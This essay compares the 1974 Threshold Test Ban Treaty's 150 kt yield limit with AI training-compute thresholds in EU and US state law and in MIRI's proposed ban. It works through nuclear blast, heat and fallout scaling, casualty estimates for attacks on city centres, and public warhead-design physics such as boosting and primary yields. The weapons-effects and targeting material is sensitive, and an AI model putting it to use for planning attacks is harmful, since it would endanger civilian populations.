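# Nuclear yield and AI training compute as things to limit: a measure of destruction compared with a proxy for capability

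## The 150-kiloton limit and the limits on training compute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that forbids underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons. Legislators in Europe and the United States have now begun to write thresholds into their laws on artificial intelligence (AI), based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some researchers want to go further and forbid training above a fixed number of operations. The parallel with the treaty is appealing because both rules turn a hard question about danger into one number that an outsider can try to check. How far the parallel holds depends on what each number measures and how closely that tracks harm.

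### What the test ban limits

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Article I bars either country from carrying out an underground weapon test above 150 kilotons at any place under its jurisdiction or control, starting on 31 March 1976. A 1963 treaty had already banned both countries' tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, so neither could legally avoid the limit by testing elsewhere.

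Ratification was slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each government announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime, and the two sides agreed on new verification protocols only in June 1990. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Russia has since replaced the Soviet Union as a party.

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. One kiloton (kt) is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, by convention 4.184 × 10^12 joules, and one megaton (Mt) is a thousand kilotons. The 150 kt limit is therefore about 6.3 × 10^14 joules. That is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) notes. Castle Bravo, the largest American test, released 15 Mt in 1954, a hundred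 times the later limit. The Soviet Tsar Bomba released about 50 Mt in 1961, more than three hundred times the limit. The treaty ruled out more than these very large tests. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 paper from the Ford White House, acknowledged that both countries had run many tests above 150 kt in the past decade.

The treaty limits tests, so it restrains weapons only by restricting what their designers can try out. It does not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. A companion treaty of 1976 covers those and applies the same 150 kt limit to each individual explosion, which closes the most obvious way around the test limit.

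### What training compute counts

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process consists of arithmetic, and a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

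FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed, and a slow chip that runs for long enough can perform as many operations as a fast one.

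Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

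Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla was trained on twenty tokens for each of its parameters. A developer who kept to that ratio and used 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times as much compute, would need a model of about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Both figures are about thirteen times Chinchilla's, and compute rises with their product. The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the computation very long inputs require. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

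Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models include both an "architecture-based" approach and a "hardware-based" one, which multiplies the number of chips by the speed each chip achieves and by the running time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can be done safely, says in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. To finish in that time, about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, each chip would have to average about 10^15 operations per second. That is close to the H100's peak speed at a numerical precision common in training. Real training runs usually achieve well below the peak,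 so the sixteen chips would probably need longer.

A harder problem is deciding which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds* finds no agreed standard. Published estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the first large stage, in which a model learns from a broad range of data. They leave out trial runs and post-training, the later stages such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. Legal definitions include more, so the same model can have a higher total in law than in a published estimate. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification by the developer. The European count is also cumulative and includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

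### The numbers in law and the proposed ban

The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two main legal thresholds, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has high-impact capabilities, and so classifies it as a model "with systemic risk", though the developer may contest the presumption. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026.

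EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the 10^25 figure, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. The Commission has the power to change the figure. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

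President Biden set the first US compute threshold in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. California's governor vetoed an early state bill that also contained a threshold. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute. All three set the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

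In October 2025, when California's law was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above its threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon. The threshold itself may change, as California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the legislature should update it.

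The example agreement in MIRI's proposal would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. Some existing models exceed that limit. By MIRI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would let people keep using such models but not train new ones at that scale.

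| Operations | Rule | Consequence above the number | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's example agreement | Advance declaration, approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Model may count as general-purpose | In use |
| 10^23, post-training only | MIRI's example agreement | Ban | Proposal |
| 10^24 | MIRI's example agreement | Ban | Proposal |
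| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification and safety duties | In force |
| 10^26 | California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | In force |
| 10^26 | New York and Illinois | Similar duties; audits in Illinois | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Each increase of one in the table's exponents means ten times the operations, so MIRI's ban would begin at a hundredth of the compute at which the American state laws start to apply. Chinchilla, at 5.9 × 10^23 operations, would be legal under all of these rules, though MIRI's would require approval first.

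### Hard caps and triggers

The rules in the table are either hard caps or triggers. A hard cap forbids anything above a number. A trigger imposes duties, such as testing or reporting, once the number is passed, but doesn't forbid anything for that reason alone. The European and American laws are triggers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations to publish a report on the model when releasing it, and to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act comes closest to a prohibition in requiring developers of that size to have a current disclosure statement on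 file before they build or run such a model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. A developer who meets these conditions may still train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 operations.

The test ban and the core of MIRI's proposal are both caps, and each also has lower thresholds that trigger oversight. The test ban's verification rules provide for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kt, and for measurement of the yield above 50 kt. *Article IV*, a full version of the proposed AI rule on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires a government to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before it starts, together with the training code and an estimate of the total compute. The run may go ahead if the agency does not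 respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period, and it can order a pause later if monitoring finds worrying behaviour.

The 150 kt limit is harder to change than the compute thresholds. It is part of the treaty text, so changing it would take an amendment between the parties. Under *Article IV*, the agreement's own secretariat may revise the compute thresholds, and a two-thirds vote of the executive council can exempt whole fields, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

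A quantity used to set a cap needs to track danger more closely than one used to set a trigger. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on paperwork and tests, but if a cap catches one, nobody gets the model at all.

### From each number to the harm

Both numbers stand in for something else that people want to prevent. The chain from yield to harm is fairly short. Yield leads to physical damage through blast, heat and radiation, and that damage leads to deaths, injuries and other losses.

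Training compute is less directly related to harm than nuclear yield is, because compute contributes to capability, meaning what the model can do. Some capabilities are dangerous, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but they cause harm only if somebody uses them or the model itself acts on them. New York's act sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and is meant to guard against a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The statute's definitions leave developers to assess whether a model that reaches the threshold could cause such an incident.

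Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often pair things other than training compute and yield. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares two physical inputs, advanced chips and enriched uranium or plutonium, since a country needs the first to build a large model and the second to build a bomb. Comparing a compute cap with the 150 kt limit is open to objection because compute is an input and yield is an output. A limit on yield directly restricts the destructive energy of the explosion. Developers use training compute before the model is finished, and the amount they use only loosely predicts what the model can do and how dangerous it will be.

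## How explosive yield translates into destruction

Physics largely determines how large an area an explosion of a given yield can destroy. The number of deaths depends much more on where the bomb explodes, at what height, and what buildings and flammable material surround it. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), still a standard reference, covers both the area destroyed and the deaths, and its rules for estimating the area are simple enough to work through by hand.

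### Blast, heat and radiation

A nuclear weapon releases its energy almost at once and in a very small space. Glasstone and Dolan's *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects* puts the temperature inside at several tens of millions of degrees. At that temperature, 70 to 80% of the energy first leaves the weapon as X-rays. In a burst low in the atmosphere, the surrounding air absorbs nearly all of these X-rays within a few feet and turns into a fireball. The fireball radiates heat and light, while the hot, compressed gas expands and drives a shock wave outwards (*General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*).

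In an ordinary air burst, about 50% of the energy goes into blast and 35% into heat, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Another 5% is initial radiation, mainly gamma rays and neutrons released in the first minute. The radioactive debris gives off the remaining 10% later as residual radiation, which makes fallout dangerous. For a 150 kt explosion, that means about 75 kt of blast and a little over 50 kt of heat.

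The share of energy that becomes heat is fairly stable. Glasstone and Dolan use 35% for every air burst below 15,000 feet (4.6 km), from 1 kt to 10 Mt. Designers can change the split, though. An enhanced-radiation warhead, or neutron bomb, puts about 30% of its energy into blast, 20% into heat and 45% into initial radiation. That is nine times the initial radiation of an ordinary warhead of the same yield.

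### Blast and the cube root of the yield

Blast damage depends largely on overpressure, the amount by which the pressure in the shock wave exceeds normal air pressure, which is 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). In *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*, Glasstone and Dolan put the start of light damage at about half a psi of overpressure. The wind behind the shock reaches 163 miles per hour at 5 psi and 294 at 10 psi.

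The distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield, for a geometric reason. As the shock wave moves out, it spreads the explosion's energy through a growing volume of air, and that volume grows as the cube of the radius R. The overpressure at the front depends on how much energy there is per unit of volume, and so on W/R³, where W is the yield. If W goes up and the overpressure is to stay the same, R³ has to go up by the same factor:

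R = R₁ × W^(1/3)

Here W is in kilotons and R₁ is the distance at which a 1 kt explosion produces the same overpressure. The area within distance R is πR², so it grows as W^(2/3). Full-scale tests confirmed the rule up to the megaton range.

The rule applies to explosions whose heights scale in the same way. The Nagasaki bomb, whose yield Glasstone and Dolan put at about 22 kt, exploded at 1,640 feet (500 m). To produce the same pattern at a different scale, a 1 kt bomb would have to explode at about 585 feet and a 1 Mt bomb at about 5,850 feet.

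Raising the yield from 15 kt, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb, to the treaty's limit of 150 kt multiplies the blast radius by 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15 and the area by 10^(2/3) ≈ 4.6. If the smaller explosion produces a given overpressure out to 2 km, over an area of 12.6 km², the larger one produces it out to 4.3 km, over 58 km². Doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Castle Bravo's yield was a hundred times the limit, but its blast would reach only 4.6 times as far as that of a 150 kt explosion and cover about 22 times the area.

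Cube-root scaling slightly understates the damage large bombs do to some buildings. At equal overpressure, the pressure wave from a 150 kt explosion also lasts 2.15 times as long as the one from a 15 kt explosion, and damage from wind drag depends on the wind's duration as well as its speed.

### Heat and prompt radiation

Heat spreads over a surface instead of filling a volume. At a distance D, the heat from the fireball covers a sphere of area 4πD², so each unit of area facing the explosion receives

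Q = f × W × τ / (4πD²)

where f is the share of the yield emitted as heat and τ is the fraction that the air lets through. If the air let everything through, the distance for a given Q would grow as the square root of the yield, and the area in direct proportion to it. Going from 15 to 150 kt would multiply the radius by 3.2 and the area by 10.

Two effects limit how far away larger explosions can start fires. First, the air absorbs and scatters more of the heat over a longer path. In Glasstone and Dolan's example, a 1 Mt burst on a day with 12-mile visibility can set newspaper alight about 7 miles away. Without losses in the air, their formula would give 11.6 miles. Second, larger explosions release their heat more slowly. By Glasstone and Dolan's figures, a 15 kt fireball emits about 80% of its heat in the first 1.4 seconds, while a 150 kt fireball takes about 3.8 seconds. Materials that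 receive their heat more slowly need more of it to catch fire. A printed newspaper page ignites at about 6 calories per square centimetre from a 35 kt burst, but needs about 15 from a 20 Mt one.

Burned areas should therefore grow faster than blast areas but more slowly than yield. The figures in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007) fit this. The paper puts the burned area at Hiroshima at 13 km² and estimates that a 150 kt explosion could ignite 100 km², nearly eight times as much.

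The range of prompt radiation, the gamma rays and neutrons of the first minute, grows less with yield than that of blast or heat. Like heat, the radiation spreads out with distance, but air also absorbs it so strongly that it reaches several kilometres at most, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. Each equal stretch of air removes roughly the same fraction of what is left, so a tenfold increase in yield adds a roughly fixed distance to the lethal range. As yields rise, blast and heat therefore kill farther out than radiation does. Even in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose was more likely to die at once from the blast or the flash. Radiation sickness was still common there, and in *Initial Nuclear Radiation* Glasstone and Dolan warn that gamma rays and neutrons can cause a considerable proportion of the casualties, though they carry only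 about 3% of the explosion's energy.

### Equivalent megatonnage

Since blast area grows more slowly than yield, adding up the yields of an arsenal gives a poor idea of what it could destroy. Analysts often use equivalent megatons (EMT) instead. The definition in *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* is

EMT = Y^(2/3)

where Y is the yield of a weapon in megatons. A single 1 Mt weapon counts as 1. A 100 kt weapon counts as 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.215, so ten of them count as about 2.2, although their combined yield is also 1 Mt. As long as their blast circles do not overlap, the ten smaller weapons expose more than twice as much ground to any given overpressure. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) compares countries' strategic arsenals in equivalent megatons for this reason, and gives warheads of up to one megaton more weight for their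 energy than larger ones.

A weapon at the 150 kt limit counts as 0.28 and Castle Bravo as 6.1. Twenty-two of the smaller weapons, with a combined yield of 3.3 Mt, would therefore cover a larger blast area than Castle Bravo did with 15 Mt. A limit on the size of each explosion doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict how many weapons a country has.

Equivalent megatonnage measures blast, so it understates the destructiveness of large weapons where fire does most of the damage. Toon and colleagues note that casualty estimates based on fire have generally been 2.5 to 4 times as high as those based on blast. The measure also suits cities better than missile silos, because accuracy matters a great deal against silos.

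### Height, fallout and weather

A bomb that explodes at the surface can damage half as much ground as the same bomb exploded in the air. In an air burst, the shock wave bounces off the ground. The reflected wave travels faster because the first wave has already heated and compressed the air, so it catches up and the two merge into a single front. Using Glasstone and Dolan's data, Toon and colleagues estimate that a ground burst exposes about half as much area to 10 psi as an air burst does, and about 38% as much to 2 psi. A ground burst also exposes only about half as much area to heat of a given intensity. The best height depends on the target, since hardened targets call for a burst at or near the surface and ordinary buildings for a higher one.

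A ground burst makes up for some of this with fallout. It throws up large amounts of dust, which carries radioactive material back to the ground within hours. Toon and colleagues calculated that fallout from a 15 kt ground burst could kill everyone who had survived the blast and fire in a strip about 8 km long and 0.35 km wide. An air burst produces almost no early fallout unless it is raining.

Fallout tracks yield even less closely over longer distances. The United States exploded about a hundred weapons, averaging 10 kt, in the air over the Nevada Test Site. Toon and colleagues report that these tests, totaling roughly 1 Mt, exposed the American population to about as much external radiation as the global fallout from 400 Mt of larger tests. The larger explosions sent their debris into the stratosphere, where much of the radioactivity decayed before the debris fell.

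Weather can change the destruction as much as a large change in yield. Glasstone and Dolan's rule of thumb is that a layer of cloud above the burst increases the heat reaching the ground by half. Snow on the ground does the same, and the two together multiply the heat by 2.25. Warm air and wind at high altitude can bend the blast wave back towards the ground, and a 17 kt air burst once broke windows 285 miles (460 km) downwind.

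The treaty's limit applies to underground tests, where soil and rock absorb nearly all of the heat. A well-contained 150 kt test need not injure anyone, though a weapon of the same yield could devastate a city. The yield of a test therefore indicates the damage the design could do elsewhere.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 was more powerful than the one it had dropped on Hiroshima three days earlier. Toon and colleagues give the yields as 21 ± 2 kt for Nagasaki and 15 ± 3 kt for Hiroshima. By the cube-root rule, the Nagasaki blast should have reached about 12% further and covered 25% more ground. Yet about 70,000 ± 10,000 people died at Nagasaki and 140,000 ± 10,000 at Hiroshima, or roughly 3,300 and 9,300 deaths per kiloton.

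Blast damage was much as the rule predicts. Glasstone and Dolan report that each type occurred at about the same distance in both cities, and a 12% difference would be easy to miss in a survey of ruins. Fire, however, severely damaged about 11 km² of Hiroshima by their figure, about four times the area at Nagasaki.

Hiroshima was flat and densely built. A mass fire developed there about 20 minutes after the explosion and drew in wind from every direction, at up to 30 or 40 miles per hour. The inward wind kept the fire from spreading much further, but the fire destroyed almost everything combustible inside the burning area. Nagasaki had undeveloped hills near the explosion, and the wind tended to push the fire up a valley where there was nothing to burn.

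Toon and colleagues calculate that the Hiroshima fires released about 3 × 10^16 joules. This is nearly 500 times the bomb's total yield of about 6.3 × 10^13 joules, and more than a thousand times the heat the bomb gave off. Almost all of the energy released that day came from burning wood, fuel and furnishings in the city, and measuring the bomb could not have captured this energy.

Fire may not explain the whole difference in deaths. Toon and colleagues found that the fraction of people killed at a given distance was similar in the two cities, though somewhat higher in Hiroshima, which suggests that much of the gap came from how many people were close to each explosion. Sources also disagree about how much hills protect against blast. Toon and colleagues think the hills sheltered parts of Nagasaki from both blast and heat, whereas Glasstone and Dolan expect hills to block heat but, in most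 circumstances, to give buildings little protection from blast.

### Deaths and smoke per kiloton

Toon and colleagues wanted to know what weapons of about the Hiroshima size would do to modern cities. They began with a survey of the dead at Hiroshima and fitted a curve to the chance of being killed at a distance r from the point directly below the explosion:

α(r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²), with σ = 1.15 km

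The curve gives a 69% chance of death at 1 km, 22% at 2 km and 3% at 3 km. Multiplying this chance by the number of people in each cell of a global population map, with cells smaller than a square kilometre, and adding up the results gives the expected number of deaths. In a city of even density, the total would equal the number of people living in an area of 2πσ², or about 8.3 km². The targets were the most crowded places in each country, spaced at least 6 km apart.

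Toon and colleagues estimate that a single 15 kt air burst would kill between 126,000 people in the United Kingdom and 760,000 in China, a sixfold difference at the same yield. Fifty such weapons would kill about 2.6 million people in Israel, 4.1 million in the United States and 16.7 million in China by their estimates. They compared the American figure with older studies of a large nuclear war, including those by Harwell (1984) and Daugherty and colleagues (1986). The last column of the table shows deaths divided by yield.

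| Attack on the United States | Weapons | Total yield | Immediate deaths | Deaths per kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toon and colleagues, city centres | 50 | 0.75 Mt | 4.1 million | about 5,400 |
| Harwell, large-scale war | over 3,000 | 1,400 Mt | 50–100 million | about 36–71 |
| Daugherty and colleagues, military targets | 3,000 | 1,340 Mt | 7–19 million | about 5–14 |

The small weapons kill about a hundred times as many people per kiloton as those in Harwell's scenario. Blast geometry explains little of this difference. The average yield in that scenario was at most about 470 kt, and by the cube-root rule, cutting it to 15 kt would increase the blast area per kiloton only about threefold. Toon and colleagues, who treat the damaged area as proportional to yield, attribute the whole difference to targeting. In the older scenarios, many weapons hit the same target or fall on missile silos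 in sparsely populated areas. A megaton weapon's zone of destruction also extends well beyond the crowded centre of even a large city.

Their smoke estimate uses the same population map. They assumed that there are 11 tonnes of combustible material per person, that all of it burns within 13 km² around each explosion, and that about 1.6% of its mass becomes soot that rain does not promptly wash out. On these assumptions, fifty weapons used on American cities would produce about 1.2 million tonnes of soot. A 1989 study by Small estimated that a war with 3,000 Mt of explosions would produce 37 million tonnes of smoke. By these estimates, the small weapons produce about 1,600 tonnes per kiloton and the large ones 12, again a ratio of around a hundred, because city centres contain far more fuel per square kilometre than suburbs and countryside. In a companion paper, Robock and colleagues found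 that the smoke from a hundred of the small explosions could disturb the climate worldwide.

The estimates of deaths are more reliable than those of smoke. Toon and colleagues acknowledge that they used upper limits for the share of fuel that burns and the share of smoke that escapes the rain, and they found few measurements of fuel in the cities of poorer countries. Using a different survey of Hiroshima would have lowered their death totals by about 30%. They also assumed that nobody evacuates or takes shelter and that modern buildings respond like those of 1945. A later article in Physics Today, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, cautions that the real curve for any city depends on its construction practices and materials. Apart from the choice of target, these uncertainties are all far smaller than a factor of a hundred. The hundredfold figure holds only if the small weapons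 hit city centres.

Glasstone and Dolan had made the same distinction between the explosion and its victims in *Biological Effects*, where they write that the range of blast, heat and initial radiation increases with yield, but that the number of casualties depends greatly on circumstances. Yield is a close and stable measure of destructive potential. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about four tonnes and some later American missile warheads only about 100 kg, but a kiloton of blast reaches no further than it did in 1945. Developers, by contrast, keep getting more capability from the same amount of training compute. The 150 kt limit thus restricts the area that a tested design could wreck, while the number of people inside that area depends on who uses the weapon and where.

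## How far a limit on test yield limited weapons

The treaty capped the yield of tests rather than of weapons, which weakens the claim that yield measures danger more directly than compute does. After 1976, American laboratories introduced warheads with several times the yield they could legally test, and missile engineers made warheads deadlier without increasing their yield. If the limit allowed both kinds of progress, then 150 kt was also a proxy, and we need to ask how loose a proxy it was.

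### Bargaining over the number

The records of the negotiation show much bargaining over the 150 kt figure but no calculation of the damage it would prevent. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in principle in March 1974 to ban explosions above some yield, but left the yield to be decided later.

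The weapons establishments on both sides wanted a treaty that would still allow some large tests. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission asked for terms that would let them modernize their forces. They proposed a threshold of seismic magnitude 5.8, with five larger tests a year for a limited period. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls from his time on the Soviet delegation that the military and the weapons ministry wanted a sliding scale: one or two tests above a megaton, three or four at 500 kt, and so on downwards. The Americans would not discuss it. The Soviet side did not want the strict monitoring such a scale would need, and a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad.

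In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told the agencies that President Nixon required a threshold of at least 100 kt, taking effect no earlier than January 1976. Nixon also ordered them to plan a testing programme that would finish "all essential testing" above 100 kt by then.

The only account of the last step is second-hand. Timerbaev's diary for March 1984 records a story he heard at an embassy reception from William Hyland, a former deputy of Kissinger's. In Hyland's version, the American military wanted 600 kt, Kissinger thought this far too high, and he and Gromyko settled on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was still slightly too high, and Nixon proposed 150 to Leonid Brezhnev at the Moscow summit. Brezhnev agreed after talking privately with his colleagues. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and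 listen. Timerbaev was not present, but he thought the story fairly reliable. It fits the American memorandum, since 150 kt is above Nixon's minimum.

The delay before the limit took effect mattered nearly as much as its size. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit records Kissinger telling Gromyko that there would be "no restrictions at all" until the treaty took effect, which he put at nearly two years away. Both countries could use that time to carry out the tests above 150 kt that they most wanted.

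The United States and the Soviet Union may not have wanted many tests above 150 kt. Timerbaev writes that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads, including those for missiles that carry several warheads each, so they had far less need for very large tests. He cites press figures of seven American tests above 150 kt between 1969 and 1973, and an official Soviet count of eighteen.

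### Testing a large warhead at a small yield

A modern strategic warhead explodes in two stages, and the hardest parts of the process happen at yields far below 150 kt. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) works through the physics using public information.

In the first stage, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts. Designers add a few grams of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At around 100 million degrees, these fuse and release a burst of neutrons that splits many more atoms, a process called boosting. The core reaches that temperature only after at least 1% of its material has split. For a core of 2 kg, about the smallest practical size, that means a yield of roughly 0.4 kt.

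The primary then has to ignite the secondary, the stage that supplies most of the yield in a large weapon. X-rays from the primary carry the energy that compresses and heats the secondary's fuel, but a heavy, weak primary loses much of its energy to heating its own debris. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that more than half of the energy comes out as X-rays once the primary yields about 0.1 kt per kilogram of its weight, which in practice means a device of about 100 kg and 10 kt.

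Designers could therefore test a primary at full yield and stay well below the treaty's limit. A Los Alamos scientist whom von Hippel and colleagues quote said that boosting, which takes place in the primary, accounted for the large majority of reliability problems found in the American stockpile.

Designers can test a whole warhead at part of its yield by removing some of the fissile or fusion material from the secondary, or by replacing it with something less reactive. They then have to calculate how the complete version would behave. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a paper for a colloquium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that some specialists thought a test at a half to a third of the design yield was enough to certify a warhead, though others disagreed. The paper assumes that designers might become more adventurous under a tighter limit and accept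 a test at a fifth of the design yield.

At these ratios, the 150 kt limit would allow new warheads of 300, 450 or 750 kt. Several weapons in the American arsenal are well above the limit. The W87, built for the MX missile, has a yield of about 300 kt. The W88, which the Navy began deploying on its Trident II submarine missiles around 1990, is usually estimated at 455 to 475 kt, a little over three times the limit. The B83, a bomb that entered service in 1983, has a maximum yield of about 1.2 Mt.

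The B83's yield is eight times the limit, more than any of the three ratios would allow. Its designers could probably use what their laboratories had learned from megaton tests before 1976. Its forerunner, the B77, was still in development when both governments began observing the 150 kt limit. About a year later, in early 1977, a working group of the Special Coordination Committee, an interagency body under President Carter, wrote that another year of tests would probably be enough to finish the B77 and a new warhead for the Minuteman missile. The group did not list the limit as an obstacle.

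Countries also use tests to check whether military equipment can survive a nearby nuclear explosion, and a small explosion can replace a large one for this purpose too. Von Hippel and colleagues calculate that equipment 40 metres from a 1 kt test receives about the same intensity of radiation as equipment 500 metres from a 150 kt test. Most American tests of this kind already had quite low yields, partly because low-yield tests were cheaper.

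### What lower limits would have blocked

A lower limit would have restrained designers much more. By the late 1980s, policymakers in Washington were seriously discussing several. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for American tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit and allowed monitoring on its territory. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

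The table lists the main options. Its judgements on the two lowest limits come from *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, and its judgement on 75 kt comes from the Special Coordination Committee. The second column assumes that designers can certify a warhead by testing it at a fifth of its full yield, which is generous to them.

| Test limit | Largest new warhead | Work that could go on | Work that would stop or slow down |
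|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 750 kt | New strategic warheads, tested at part of their yield | Full-yield tests of larger warheads |
| 75 kt | 375 kt | Much of the planned modernization of American tactical weapons | New warheads as large as the W88 |
| 5–10 kt | 25–50 kt | Reliability tests of primaries, some at part yield; most tests of weapons effects | New high-yield strategic warheads |
| 1–2 kt | 5–10 kt | Neutron warheads, some artillery shells, physics experiments | New primaries for high-yield weapons |

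The important reduction is from 75 to 10 kt, where the limit begins to restrict tests of primaries. Most American primaries yield between 5 and 20 kt, so lowering the limit from 150 to 75 kt would still allow every one of them to be tested at full yield. Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, similarly wrote in 1977 that tests below five or ten kilotons could do little to improve strategic forces, as opposed to maintaining them.

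Von Hippel and colleagues concede that even a 1 kt limit would still allow exotic weapons of less than a kiloton, and research that might help a country build larger ones if the treaty collapsed. Such a limit would also have needed much better monitoring. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which reported on seismic verification in 1988, thought existing methods could police a 10 kt limit with high confidence, but not a much lower one.

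OTA also gave a practical reason not to set a limit by seismology alone. Measurements always scatter, so negotiators should avoid a limit just below the yield of an especially valuable test, where a small violation or error would matter a great deal. They might also deliberately choose a higher limit to permit certain kinds of testing. The American conditions of 1974 fit this second reason well.

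Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*, proposed a limit of 1 kt, with an average of one test a year allowed at up to 15 kt to check that old weapons still worked. Occasional larger tests would let designers develop new weapons only slowly, because even a modestly improved version of an existing warhead typically took about ten tests to certify. In the same issue of Science, Miller, Brown and Nordyke opposed any reduction below 150 kt, arguing that new test bans would distract the two governments from negotiating cuts in their arsenals. That objection applies to some extent to every limit in the table, since limiting tests doesn't remove existing weapons.

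### Accuracy as a substitute for yield

Reduced-yield testing let designers exceed the number. Better guidance made the number less important, at least against missile silos and other hardened targets. A silo can withstand enormous pressure, so the warhead has to explode very close to it. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land, and they often combine it with yield in a single figure for lethality:

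K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Here Y is the yield in megatons and CEP is usually in nautical miles. The numerator is the equivalent megatonnage, which is used to compare blast areas.

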